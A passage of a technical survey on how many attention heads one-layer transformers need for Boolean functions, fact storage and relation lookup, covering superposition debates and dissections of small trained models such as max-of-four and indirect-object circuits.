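For other functions, threshold degree can be too low an estimate. The example of Viswanathan and colleagues has ten bits in two groups of five. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Let S be the sum of the first group, T the sum of the second, and A the number of places where the groups agree minus the number where they differ. The answer is yes if

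S · T − 3A

is positive. This expression is never 0, because it always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. It multiplies at most two bits together and includes XOR as a special case, so the function has threshold degree 2. Yet it needs at least three heads.

This is because the function contains a lookup. Suppose the second group has a single −1, at place j. Then T is 3 and A is S minus twice the j-th entry of the first group. The expression reduces to 6 times that entry, so the model has to output the entry's value, whatever the other four are.

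Two heads can't do this for all five places. Their polynomial F is (tD₁ + N₁)D₂ + N₂D₁, a sum of two products in which each factor is a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. The coefficients of F for pairs with one bit from each group form a 5 × 5 table. Each product contributes two tables of rank 1 to this table, one for each choice of which factor supplies the bit from the first group, so the table has rank at most 4.

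The five lookups require rank 5. Each setting of the second group gives a list of five weights for the bits of the first group, and the absolute value of the weight on the bit to be reported must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other four. Five such lists, each with a different dominant weight, must be linearly independent. The full proof first removes the other terms of F by combining its values on four inputs, which are made by flipping all the bits of the first group, all the bits of the second, both groups or neither.

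GPT-5.6 Sol, which derived the theorem about one head, also found this function. It first produced a 128-bit example in under seven minutes, and the team then asked for smaller ones that would be easy to verify in Lean. The lower bound and the count for symmetric functions came from a run of about nine and a half hours, without web access or further help after the initial prompt. The team told the model in that prompt to assume that a complete answer existed and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the model repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and proposed a new bound that was weaker than an existing one.

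Lean checked these proofs as well, but not whether the formal statements matched the intended claims, which a Lean expert checked by hand. For parity and symmetric functions, the other groups reached the same numbers with their own proofs. The ten-bit example is supported only by the formal check and the written proof, but both are public.

### Every function of n bits

With enough heads, a single layer can compute any yes-or-no function. Every such function is a sum of ANDs with whole-number coefficients. XOR, for instance, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore use one head for each AND, and the readout multiplies the heads' outputs by the coefficients.

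A head computes the AND of a chosen set of bits by attending to "?" unless one of those bits is 0. The head's value for "?" is 1 and its value for any bit, whether "0" or "1", is 0, so its output equals the share of attention on "?". Suppose "?" has a raw weight, before normalization, of 0.0067. In the chosen set, each "0" has a raw weight of 1 and each "1" has 0.000045, while bits outside the set have almost none. If the set has two bits and both are 1, "?" gets 98.7% of the attention. If one of them is 0, that bit gets nearly all the attention and "?" gets 0.7%. More extreme attention scores bring the outputs as close to 1 and 0 as needed.

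There are 2ⁿ possible ANDs of n bits, counting the empty one, so this method needs at most 2ⁿ heads. It often uses more heads than necessary, such as three for XOR and 2ⁿ − 1 for the parity of n bits. The method also works on any polynomial with the right signs, not just the function itself. For the ten-bit function, the polynomial has 35 terms besides the constant, so the function's head complexity is between 3 and 35.

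Viswanathan and colleagues reach 2ⁿ − 1 heads in a different way. They read the input as a binary number, so each of the 2ⁿ inputs has its own value. A sum of 2ⁿ − 1 suitable fractions and a constant can take any desired values at these 2ⁿ points.

Most functions can't be computed with far fewer heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all functions of n bits need at least a constant times 2ⁿ/n² heads, by counting how many functions k heads can represent. A function of n bits assigns one of two answers to each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. In a model with k heads, about 4kn raw weights and values determine all the answers, and each answer is the sign of a polynomial in these numbers. A theorem from 1968 implies that such polynomials can produce at most 2^(ckn²) patterns of signs, where c is a constant. Unless k is at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n², the model can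 therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the functions.

For 20 bits, 2ⁿ is about a million and 2ⁿ/n² is about 2,600, so the gap between the bounds is large. The counting argument also doesn't identify any specific function that needs many heads. Parity, the standard hard case, needs only n heads, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a natural family of functions whose head complexity grows exponentially.

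### Why wider vectors can't replace a head

As with one head, width affects the answer only through the raw weights and values. Rajaraman and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on useful width. For a fixed query, each head has one vector that determines the scores and one that determines what a token adds to the readout. With k heads, the output depends on the token embeddings only through their dot products with these 2k vectors. Any function that k heads can compute is therefore possible with 2k + 1 dimensions. For example, a model with three heads and 10,000 dimensions can't compute any yes-or-no function that three heads can't compute with seven dimensions.

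On precision, they observe that being right on every input amounts to satisfying a finite list of polynomial inequalities. If any real numbers satisfy the list, so do some fractions whose numerators and denominators stay below a known limit. The number of digits this allows is exponential in the number of weights and values, so it is not a useful estimate in practice. But it shows that any function computable with infinitely precise arithmetic is also computable with finite precision.

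Width can make up for a missing head when the model must answer more than one yes-or-no question. Hsu and Xu study a layer where one linear readout of the output must find the smallest number in a list and another must find the largest. Two heads do this efficiently, one for each task. For two bits, XOR is the maximum minus the minimum.

A single head can also compute both the minimum and the maximum if the vectors are wide enough. If the head attends equally to every number in the list, and each number from 1 to M has its own coordinate, the output is a histogram of the list. To find the minimum, the readout can score each candidate by how often it occurs, minus n times the number of smaller entries in the list. The smallest number present gets a positive score, and every other candidate gets zero or less. The maximum works the same way with larger entries. This takes M dimensions, whereas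 the codes in the previous section need only about 8 ln M for each head.

Hsu and Xu prove that one head can't come close to that saving. Let d be the number of dimensions of the values, p the number of binary digits after the point in each entry, and ℓ the maximum length of a value vector. Then

d · (1 + p + log₂ ℓ)

must be at least about √M or n/2, whichever is smaller. For a list of 20,003 numbers between 1 and 100,000,001, the product has to be at least 10,001. With two heads, each head uses 148 dimensions with entries of 1 and −1, which gives a product of about 680.

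The proof uses the amount of attention the head gives each number. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that, however the head assigns raw weights to M numbers, there is a subset of about √M numbers whose weights only rise or only fall as the numbers increase. If the weights rise, the smaller numbers get less attention than the larger ones, so the readout can identify the minimum only if each number's value vector is clearly different from those of all the larger numbers in the subset. If the weights fall, the same problem arises for the maximum. That many vectors can be told apart only if they have many dimensions or the readout can resolve very small differences between them.

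### Trading heads for a more powerful readout

All the counts for yes-or-no functions so far assume a linear readout. Hsu and Xu also allow a readout that takes the sign of a polynomial in the entries of the final vector. If the polynomial has degree D and there are H heads, D × H must be at least the threshold degree of the function. For symmetric functions, any D and H that satisfy this are enough. The parity of 12 bits takes 12 heads with a linear readout, 6 with a quadratic one, and 1 with a readout of degree 12.

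The simplest case is computing the XOR of two bits with one head. If the head attends equally to both bits, its output z is their average, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. The readout can then compute XOR from the sign of the quadratic (z − 0.25)(0.75 − z), which is positive at 0.5 and negative at 0 and 1. The head only has to give a different output for each number of 1s.

Feed-forward layers have a similar effect, and two papers that came before the exact count include them. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity at every input length, even with a feed-forward layer after the attention. The result covers a more realistic architecture, but it doesn't give the number of heads needed for any particular length.

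Hsu (2026) made the dependence on heads explicit in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, and proved that a model with h heads can compute the parity of n bits only if h × p is at least n/4. The readout may be a ratio of two polynomials, each of degree at most p, and the model may answer at the last bit, so that the query depends on that bit. One factor of two in the 4 comes from this varying query, because each sum in a head can contain products of the last bit with another bit. The other comes from the division in the readout, because the classical theorem behind the proof limits the combined degree of the numerator and denominator.

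With a linear readout, Hsu's bound shows that the parity of n bits needs at least n/4 heads, and the exact hierarchy raises this to n − 1. Holding the last bit at 0 fixes the query and leaves the parity of the other n − 1 bits, which needs n − 1 heads by the hierarchy. That many are also enough in a model with a direct path and a separate vector for each combination of token and position. In that model, the heads and the direct path write only what the last token supplies, with the sign reversed when the last bit is 1. The other bits change only the denominators. For n = 2 this gives one head, matching the XOR construction in the previous section.

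Hsu extends the bound to feed-forward networks with ReLU by approximating them with ratios of polynomials. GPT-5.5 derived and wrote up this part of the paper. For one hidden layer with m units, the number of heads times m must grow almost in proportion to n. This assumes limits on the sizes of the weights and of the attention output, and a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. Without a limit on the number of units, one head is enough, because the head can compute the fraction of ones and a large enough network can compute parity from that fraction.

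### What fewer heads can still achieve

The exact counts require the right answer on every input, and the number of heads needed can change considerably if a few errors are allowed. The alternating sum shows that k heads make at least one mistake on any set of inputs obtained by fixing all but k + 1 of the bits, so their error rate on parity is at least 1 in 2 to the power k + 1. This gives the limit of three correct answers out of four for one head and two bits, and a minimum of one mistake in 1,024 inputs for nine heads and ten bits.

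The count for symmetric functions shows that nine heads can reach this limit. They can compute a function that matches parity on every input except the one with ten ones, because that function changes its answer only nine times as the number of ones increases. Five heads can match parity on inputs with two to seven ones and give a constant answer on either side of that range. This is wrong only for the 56 of 1,024 inputs with one, eight or ten ones, so five heads can be right on 94.5% of inputs. A trained model could therefore look almost perfect on ten-bit parity with half the heads that the theorem requires. However, Hsu derives a bound implying that, for a fixed number of heads and a fixed readout degree, accuracy on parity falls towards 50% as inputs grow.

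None of these results concerns training, and a model with enough heads may still fail to learn the function. The cancellation between the heads in the four-bit example suggests one reason. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long enough inputs, arbitrarily small changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity lead to a high loss. Transformers whose answers depend so strongly on every bit take up a small part of the space of possible weights, which makes them hard to reach by training.

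## How heads store and share many token relations

Each head count in the previous section is for a single function. A language model also has to store many small, unrelated facts about tokens, such as which surname goes with which first name. The number of these facts a layer can hold depends on what counts as one fact, and published answers use different units.

### Memorised sequences and stored facts

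*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) proves a lower bound on how many associations a transformer can memorise. An association pairs one complete input sequence with one next token, and the model has memorised it if that token gets the largest logit. One attention layer with H heads of dimension d_h and embedding dimension d can memorise at least H·d_h + d associations, for sequences of any fixed length. With 12 heads of dimension 64 and d = 768, that is 1,536 associations. An earlier theorem by Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2024) guaranteed H(d_h − 1) + 1 associations, or 757 for the same layer, and applied only to sequences of at most d tokens.

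In the proof, each sequence gets its own list of numbers, with d_h from each head before its output matrix and another d from the direct path. If the lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, we can solve a system of linear equations for output matrices that turn each list into any final vector we want. The hard step is showing that some choice of queries and keys makes the lists independent. Query-key matrices of rank 1 are enough, because they only have to make the sequences distinguishable.

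The theorem guarantees a minimum that is low for a layer with about 2.4 million attention weights. Dana and colleagues also trained small layers on all 2,500 two-token inputs from a vocabulary of 50, each with one correct continuation. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, as the formula predicts, but much faster than it predicts. With 20 heads, accuracy rose roughly with the square of d_h, whereas the formula predicts a linear increase. The number of weights grows only in proportion to d_h, so wider heads stored more per weight, up to d_h = d.

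A count of associations ignores any pattern that the facts share. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studies facts with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Astrid born_in Singapore". The model sees the first two tokens and predicts the third. In one example, a single head stores six facts although all its attention scores are equal. Its OV table is:

| Source | Malaysia | Singapore |
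|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

Each token gets half of the attention. "Astrid born_in" therefore adds 1 to Singapore and nothing to Malaysia, while "Astrid lives_in" does the reverse. Bernard's and Colin's entries outweigh those of both predicates, so the head's output favors Singapore for Bernard and Malaysia for Colin, whichever predicate is used.

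This works because the facts happen to fit a sum of contributions. If Colin had instead been born in Malaysia and lived in Singapore, the opposite of Astrid, the facts would form an XOR of person and predicate. No sum of contributions can produce an XOR, so the attention would have to vary with the pair.

Wong measures such regularities by the rank of the three-way table of subjects, predicates and objects, which is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to the table. One database of eight facts in the paper has rank 5. Wong hypothesised that a layer can memorise a database only if the layer's rank, defined in the same way, is higher than the database's. This was only partly true, because a model can give the correct answer the highest score without reproducing the table. Capacity depended more on the dimension of the values and outputs than on that of the queries and keys.

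### Relations that tell a head where to attend

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, puts the storage in the queries and keys instead. A relation here is an ordered pair of tokens, u and v, such that u should attend to v in every context that contains both, whereas an association concerns a single sequence. The resource for storing relations is the total key dimension, the number of heads times d_h.

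A counting argument limits what any division into heads can achieve. The query and key matrices together contain 2d numbers for each unit of total key dimension. If each number has a fixed precision, the matrices have a limited number of settings, and every possible set of relations needs a setting of its own. For m′ relations among m tokens, the total key dimension must therefore be at least on the order of

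(m′/d) · log(m²/m′)

Apart from the logarithm, the number of relations can grow only in proportion to the number of query and key weights.

To see what several heads contribute, Adler gives each token exactly one target, so that no token needs to attend to two places. He assigns every token a signature, a random list of d_h entries, each 1 or −1. A token's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. The score for the right target is d_h, while the score for a wrong one is usually around √d_h. If every token had its own dimension in the residual stream, one head with a few times log m dimensions would be enough.

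In practice there are many more tokens than dimensions, so their embeddings overlap. A query then contains traces of other tokens' signatures, and so does a key. These traces add noise to the scores, and the noise grows with the number of relations in the head. For a head that handles B of them, d_h has to grow in proportion to (B/d)² · log m to keep the right target ahead. With eight times as many tokens as dimensions, the requirement works out as follows, in multiples of log m and with the constant factor left out:

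| Heads | Relations per head | Dimension per head | Total key dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8d | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 4d | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 2d | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | d | 1 | 8 |

Adding more heads doesn't reduce the total further, because each head still needs enough dimensions to tell the signatures apart. The total for eight heads matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The figure for one head applies only to this construction, and Adler doesn't rule out a better single-head design.

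Trained models showed the same pattern. With 64 to 512 tokens in 16 to 64 dimensions, a single head often failed to recover the relations reliably at any size tried, while several narrow heads succeeded at a smaller total size. The heads in the smallest successful models had 5 to 24 dimensions each, and the best number of heads rose roughly with m/d.

The advantage requires the layer to combine the heads' scores nonlinearly. If the layer added the scores, the heads would act as one wide head and the noise would return. Adler's main model takes the largest score from any head. In a version with an ordinary softmax in each head, his construction needs an extra factor of log m, but several heads still do better than one.

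The theory leaves out the values, on the grounds that no OV circuit can reliably repair attention to the wrong token. One experiment included values but computed them with a fixed random matrix, so it doesn't show how much learned values could store. A more realistic test used a full transformer block, with a small feed-forward layer and GPT-2's embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The model had to recall a token's partner, find the pair in the context containing that partner, and output the pair's other member. Each pair occupied a single position. At total key dimensions of 256 and 512, some single-head runs failed completely and the rest levelled off at about 81% accuracy, while models with several heads came close to perfect accuracy at 512. At a total of 64, eight heads were too many because each had only 8 dimensions.

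Wong's example and Adler's theory place the storage in opposite halves of the head, partly because the inputs differ. Wong's input has only two tokens, so the head doesn't need to search for the relevant one. In most of Adler's experiments the context has 16 tokens, so a head has to find the right one before its values can help.

### When one wide head does better

Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, describe a task for which narrow heads are a poor choice, however many there are. Given a query vector and several candidate vectors, all of length 1, the layer has to output the candidate nearest to the query. Because the vectors all have length 1, this is the candidate with the largest dot product with the query. A single head with d_h = d can approximate the exact answer as closely as desired by using this dot product, multiplied by a large number,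 as its attention score and copying the candidate with the highest score.

Heads of a lower rank r receive only r numbers about each candidate. Amsel and colleagues prove that a layer of such heads needs at least on the order of (d/r) to the power 1/ε heads to reach a mean squared error of ε in high dimensions. If the error has to be very small for a given d, the number becomes exponential, and with d = 768 and r = 64 the formula gives about 2⁴⁷⁰ heads, times an unspecified constant. These bounds hold even with only two candidates, and whatever rule each head uses to compute its attention weights from the query and the r numbers.

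The two results are compatible because one task needs a separate softmax for each group of relations, while the other needs a single softmax over everything. Suppose vectors have four entries, which contribute 5, −1, −1 and −1 to the first candidate's lead over the second. The total is 2, so the first candidate is nearer. One wide head adds the contributions before its softmax and picks correctly. Four heads that each read one entry apply a softmax to each contribution separately, so if their attention is sharp, three of them copy the wrong candidate. Flatter attention would better preserve the sizes of the contributions, but the heads would then write a blend of the two candidates.

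In Adler's task, by contrast, one head stores the relation for a given token and the other heads' scores are only noise, so adding all the scores before a single softmax is harmful. His tokens also come from a fixed list, and a few dimensions are enough to tell them apart, whereas a nearest-neighbour search uses vectors that can point in any direction and depends equally on every dimension.

The choice matters in practice because standard transformers set d_h to d divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Amsel and colleagues repeated an experiment in which transformers learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and found that models with fewer, wider heads were significantly more accurate with the same number of parameters. In Adler's experiments, however, dividing the same total among more heads usually helped. A language model presumably has to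 do both kinds of work, and neither result shows what mixture of head sizes would suit it.

### The hypothesis of attention head superposition

The noise in Adler's heads comes from superposition, in which token embeddings share dimensions. Earlier work on feed-forward networks found that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at once. The features have overlapping directions, and the network tolerates small errors when two overlapping features are active together.

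In May 2023, Anthropic suggested that models might share heads among attention tasks in a similar way, with more tasks than heads. It trained one-layer models on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams all had the same source token, so two of them could be 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5.

As with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the correct output seemed to depend on which token the head is reading from, information that the attended token doesn't contain. The team interpreted the models' spreading of each rule over several heads as superposition, and warned that studying a single head in isolation could give a misleading picture of its role.

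A head can get the missing information simply by attending to the current token. The solution from the section on three-token rules does this with a copying head and a negative-copying head. Together, the two heads implement any number of these rules exactly if they have enough dimensions to keep the rules distinct.

A commenter on later work therefore objected that the example did not show superposition. Superposition should involve more tasks than the heads could handle separately, and it should cause some interference. In this example, two heads implement all the rules as one conditional operation, with zero error. The rules outnumbered the heads only because the researchers counted each skip-trigram as a separate rule. Anthropic had found the two-head solution itself by July 2023 and wrote that it was no longer certain "superposition" was the right term.

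### A second toy model, and a simpler solution to it

Greenspan and Wynroe then designed the signal-pair task described in the section on three-token rules. In this task, the current token is always 0 and carries no information. The model has to tell apart the ten pairs of signals from 1 to 4, including doubles, and ignore the noise tokens 5 to 11. They called the task OV-coherent because the destination never changes, though what a head should write still depends on a token it isn't reading.

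In the trained two-head model, each head reads only the signal it ranks highest, and the two rankings run in roughly opposite orders. If the input contains 3 and 4, this happens:

| Head | Ranking | Token read | Token ruled out | Pairs it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 | (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 4) |
| 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1 | (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4) |

Both heads support (3, 4), and their other suggestions don't coincide. Greenspan and Wynroe regarded this constructive interference as computation in superposition.

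The same commenter replied that one head could do the task by attending equally to both signals. Each signal adds 2 to every pair that contains it, or 3 to its own double. With 3 and 4 in the input, the totals before attention halves them are 4 for (3, 4), 3 for the doubles (3, 3) and (4, 4), and at most 2 for any other pair. If both signals are 3, then (3, 3) gets 6 and the other pairs with a 3 get 4. This OV table has rank 4, so the head needs four dimensions. On this view, the two trained heads, with five dimensions each, shared one computation that either could have done alone. Each did about half a task, whereas in superposition each would do more than one.

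One of the two researchers largely agreed and no longer thought that distributed work and interference were enough for superposition. He added that two heads with one dimension each had also solved the task perfectly, and he thought this solution did rely on the rankings.

A short calculation shows that the task doesn't require rankings even then. Give the signals 1, 2, 3 and 4 the values 0, 1, 4 and 6. All ten pairs then have different sums:

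| Pair | 1,1 | 1,2 | 2,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,4 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

If S is the sum for the signals in the input and y is the sum for a candidate pair, the logit 2Sy − y² is largest when y equals S. One head can write 2Sy by attending equally to both signals, and the other can write the fixed amount −y², with each head needing one dimension. A single head with two dimensions can also write both parts, so even four is more than necessary when only the top answer has to be right.

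The trained models usually learned the opposite rankings even when the heads were wide enough for the simpler solution, which suggests that training favors them. Below three dimensions, some runs divided attention between the signals in ways that Greenspan and Wynroe found hard to interpret. Opposite rankings ensure that at least one head reads each signal that is present. They also make it possible to infer that a head's higher-ranked signal is absent when the head reads the lower-ranked one. Both properties would be useful in a larger model, whether or not we call them superposition.

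### What would show that heads are in superposition

Both toy models began with a task and a guess about its natural parts. A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) avoided the guess by starting from known parts. The team defined five artificial heads with random attention patterns and OV circuits, both mostly zeros, and trained a model to imitate their combined output with two heads. The model arranged the five in a geometry that closely resembled the one found earlier for features in superposition. This geometry mostly did not appear when the OV circuits were dense, which fits the idea that sharing works only if the shared parts rarely interfere with each other.

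But the model received the five attention patterns as input and learned only how to mix them, so it never had to produce the mixed patterns with queries, keys and a softmax. A ReLU after the heads, which an attention-only layer doesn't have, also helped clean up the output. The experiment shows that two mixed heads can replace five under favourable conditions, but not that an attention layer would learn to do this.

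Evidence from language models mostly concerns work that several heads share. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds a feature for questions that begin with "Which", and three heads in one layer each contribute substantially to it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a model's heads with a larger set of learned attention units and reports that about 25% of these units are spread across several of the original heads. Such findings would also appear if the heads were redundant, or if training had split a simple computation oddly, as it did in both toy models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) looked for real examples in how models recall facts, but left finding clear ones to future work.

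*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tries a more direct test. Heads in the second layer of its model put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. The paper removes all but one head and sharpens that head's softmax to see whether it could attend more accurately on its own. It offers the result as preliminary evidence of superposition.

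A stronger case would need a count of heads that doesn't depend on how we describe the task. A lower bound on the number of heads would work because it applies to every possible solution. For instance, the previous section showed that one narrow head provably can't find both the smallest and the largest number in a long list, though two can. A model with fewer heads than such a bound requires must make errors. Superposition predicts that these errors will be concentrated on inputs where two tasks that share a head are both active, and that the tasks will move to separate heads when the model has more of them.

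*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a similar separation in a model that has to solve two regression problems at once. With four heads, the model uses a separate pair for each problem, one head with a positive effect and one with a negative effect. When it has only three, one head is shared, with a positive effect for one problem and a negative effect for the other, and the model only approximates the four-head solution.

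The predicted errors are easier to find inside a single head, where the number of dimensions strictly limits how many relations can have their own independent direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) trains a head with five dimensions to match between five and ten pairs of features. Most of the head's directions still serve one pair each, and the extra pairs mostly share the weakest direction. The head can't distinguish the pairs that share a direction, so it sometimes matches a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

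## Trained one-layer models taken apart

The constructions in the previous sections show what attention heads can do with suitable weights. To find out which weights training produces, researchers have trained one-layer models on tasks small enough that every head can be examined. Some of these models work almost exactly as the theory suggests, while others fail to learn a solution that they could represent.

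### Finding the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies the most thoroughly checked case, models trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, 32 dimensions and learned positional embeddings, with no feed-forward layer, biases or layer normalisation. The team trained 151 models from different random starting weights. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

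In the QK circuit, the attention score depends almost entirely on the source number. Each increase of 1 in that number raises the score by about 1.24, which multiplies the raw weight by about 3.4. In a singular value decomposition of the QK table, one component is about 620 times as strong as the next. This component rises with the source number and hardly changes with the destination. Removing the positional part of the scores left accuracy unchanged.

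The OV circuit copies the attended number, raising its logit by about 22 more than it raises the other numbers' logits on average. For numbers from about 7 upward, the number's own logit also rises more than any other. Only about one random input in 7,000 consists entirely of smaller numbers.

The factor of 3.4 is only just large enough. In the list "41 41 41 42", if the head copied all numbers equally strongly, the 42 would need more than three times the raw weight of each 41 to outweigh the three of them together. With a factor of 3.4, it gets 53% of the attention.

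### Turning the explanation into a proof

Running a model on every input proves its accuracy exactly, but the number of inputs multiplies by 64 with each extra position. The team therefore looked for shorter proofs. Each one combines a general argument with a computation on the model's weights, and the argument guarantees that the number computed is never higher than the true accuracy. The amount of computation serves as the length of the proof. The team tried 102 strategies on each of the 151 models. These are some of them, with the average guarantee:

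| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one group | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second strategy works because of the shared softmax denominator. For the list "50 7 33 20", multiplying the lead of 50 over any other number by that denominator gives a sum with one term per source token. Apart from small effects of position, this sum is the average of the sums for "50 7 7 20" and "50 33 33 20". If 50 leads in both of those, it also leads in the mixed list. So the proof only has to cover these simpler lists, each defined by its largest number, its last number and one other. There are at most 64³ of them, or about 262,000. The proof loses some accuracy because one failure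 among the simpler lists counts against every list that relies on it.

The third strategy relies on knowing what the head does. Since small numbers get little attention, the proof can assume the worst case for their contribution to the head's output without weakening the guarantee much. The proof also considers parts of the computation separately, which can weaken the guarantee when the parts depend on the same number. Suppose one part is 0 when a number is 1 and 10 when it is 2, while another part is 10 and then 0 for the same two values. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The correction moves the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

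Better understanding shortens a proof by reducing how much the computation must look up. The team measured this by counting the free values that a proof leaves unexplained. Running every input leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 logits on each input. The second strategy leaves about 2¹⁴, roughly the number of entries in the QK, OV and direct-path tables. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Proofs that replace the QK table with its strongest component gave higher guarantees for models where that component was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long.

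The team couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with the OV circuit. They attributed this partly to not understanding how the circuit copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions.

Small approximation errors also weakened the proofs. The QK table is a product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and the embeddings again. Replacing each with its strongest component leaves only a small remainder. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the four remainders could combine, and that worst case is so many orders of magnitude larger than the actual error that the guarantee becomes worthless. The remainders don't reinforce one another like that in the trained models, but the team knew no way to prove this except by multiplying out the matrices. A crude treatment of the direct path similarly reduced the guarantee to about 0.0003%, or 57 of the 16.8 million inputs,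 although that path hardly affects the answers.

Much of the loss in the guarantee comes from assuming the worst about errors that are harmless in practice, so a guarantee of 70% doesn't mean that the explanation covers 70% of what the model does. The team suggests estimating typical errors instead, though the result would no longer be certain. It also acknowledges that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models.

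### The name that appears only once

Finding a maximum suits a single head because attention favours the highest score. The task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* looks harder. The input is a start token, three names and a separator, and the model answers at the separator. For "John Mary John", the answer is Mary. The models have eight dimensions and no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. With six names there are only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show how the models would perform on unfamiliar inputs.

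The trained one-head model can't choose between the two names because it reads the first two positions about equally and copies both. The two-head model, which is always right, has the same number of parameters because each head is half as wide. Its first head also copies the first two names. Its second head mostly writes the right name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name largely cancels when the model adds the two heads' outputs. Part of the second head's output also supports both names, so the two heads' roles overlap.

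Giving all the names the same average embedding left the first head's attention pattern unchanged, which supports the account that it attends by position. With this change, the second head read mostly from the third name. A model trained without positional embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy.

According to the paper, the second head always reads the third name and whichever earlier name is not repeated. That can't be true of every individual input. The query at the separator never changes, so the ratio between the attention weights of the first two names can't depend on the third. Competition can still produce the pattern on average. Suppose that the raw weight of name A is 9 and that of name B is 1, whatever the position:

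| Names | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B B | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| B A A | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Average when the third repeats the second | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| A B A | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| B A B | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Average when the third repeats the first | 28% | 44% | 28% |

Both averages favour the unrepeated name, but the head simply favours A. If the trained head works this way, it ranks the names, much like the heads in the signal-pair task.

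The paper also analyses the eigenvalues of the QK tables and finds a strong negative one in the second head. The eigenvalues are hard to interpret here because they depend on all the rows of a table, but only one row affects the model's answers, since the model answers only at the separator.

### A single head that can do the same task

One head can solve the task, although the paper concludes from failed training that it can't. A direct construction of suitable weights numbers the names from 1 to 6 and makes each name's raw weight proportional to its number t.

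- In the first two positions, name t has a raw weight of t and adds 100/t to its own logit per unit of weight. Each of the two names therefore contributes 100 to itself.
- In the third position, the raw weight is only 0.005t, but the positional embedding contributes −400y to the logit of every name y. After weighting, this is −2ty. The name also adds 0.5 to its own logit.
- The start token has a raw weight of 1 and contributes y² to every name y.

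The terms y² and −2ty add up to (y − t)² − t², which is lowest when y = t. The repeated name therefore loses to the other name in the sentence. The bonus of 100 keeps both ahead of names that haven't appeared. Before the division by the total weight, two of the inputs give these logits:

| Names | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 5 5 | −9 | 84 | −21 | −24 | 75.5 | −24 |
| 2 5 2 | −3 | 96.5 | −3 | 0 | 105 | 12 |

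The right name comes out highest in both cases, and the same sums give the right answer for all 60 inputs. Eight dimensions are enough: six for the names, one for the scores and one for the query. The message from the third position is always the same, and the name there determines only how much attention the message gets.

So the two-head model does better because training finds a solution for it. A one-head solution also exists, but gradient descent doesn't reach it, possibly because it needs large values with tiny attention weights and an exact balance between several terms.

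The paper's third model has two layers with one head each, so the second head can use the first head's output. The first head gathers information about the earlier names at the third name, and the second head mostly reads from there. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value and 27% for the key. By this test, the values matter almost as much as the queries and far more than the keys, although according to the paper's abstract the layers interact mainly through queries and keys.

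### Counting with sixteen heads

*Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) examines whether heads in the same layer divide a task or all attempt it. The attention-only models have no positional embeddings and read a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by "=". They must then output "4" if the string has more 1s than 0s and "5" if not, followed by an end token. Training strings contained at most 100 of each digit, while test strings contained 151 to 200 0s and 151 to 200 1s. Models with 16 two-dimensional heads almost always reached near-perfect accuracy on the test strings.

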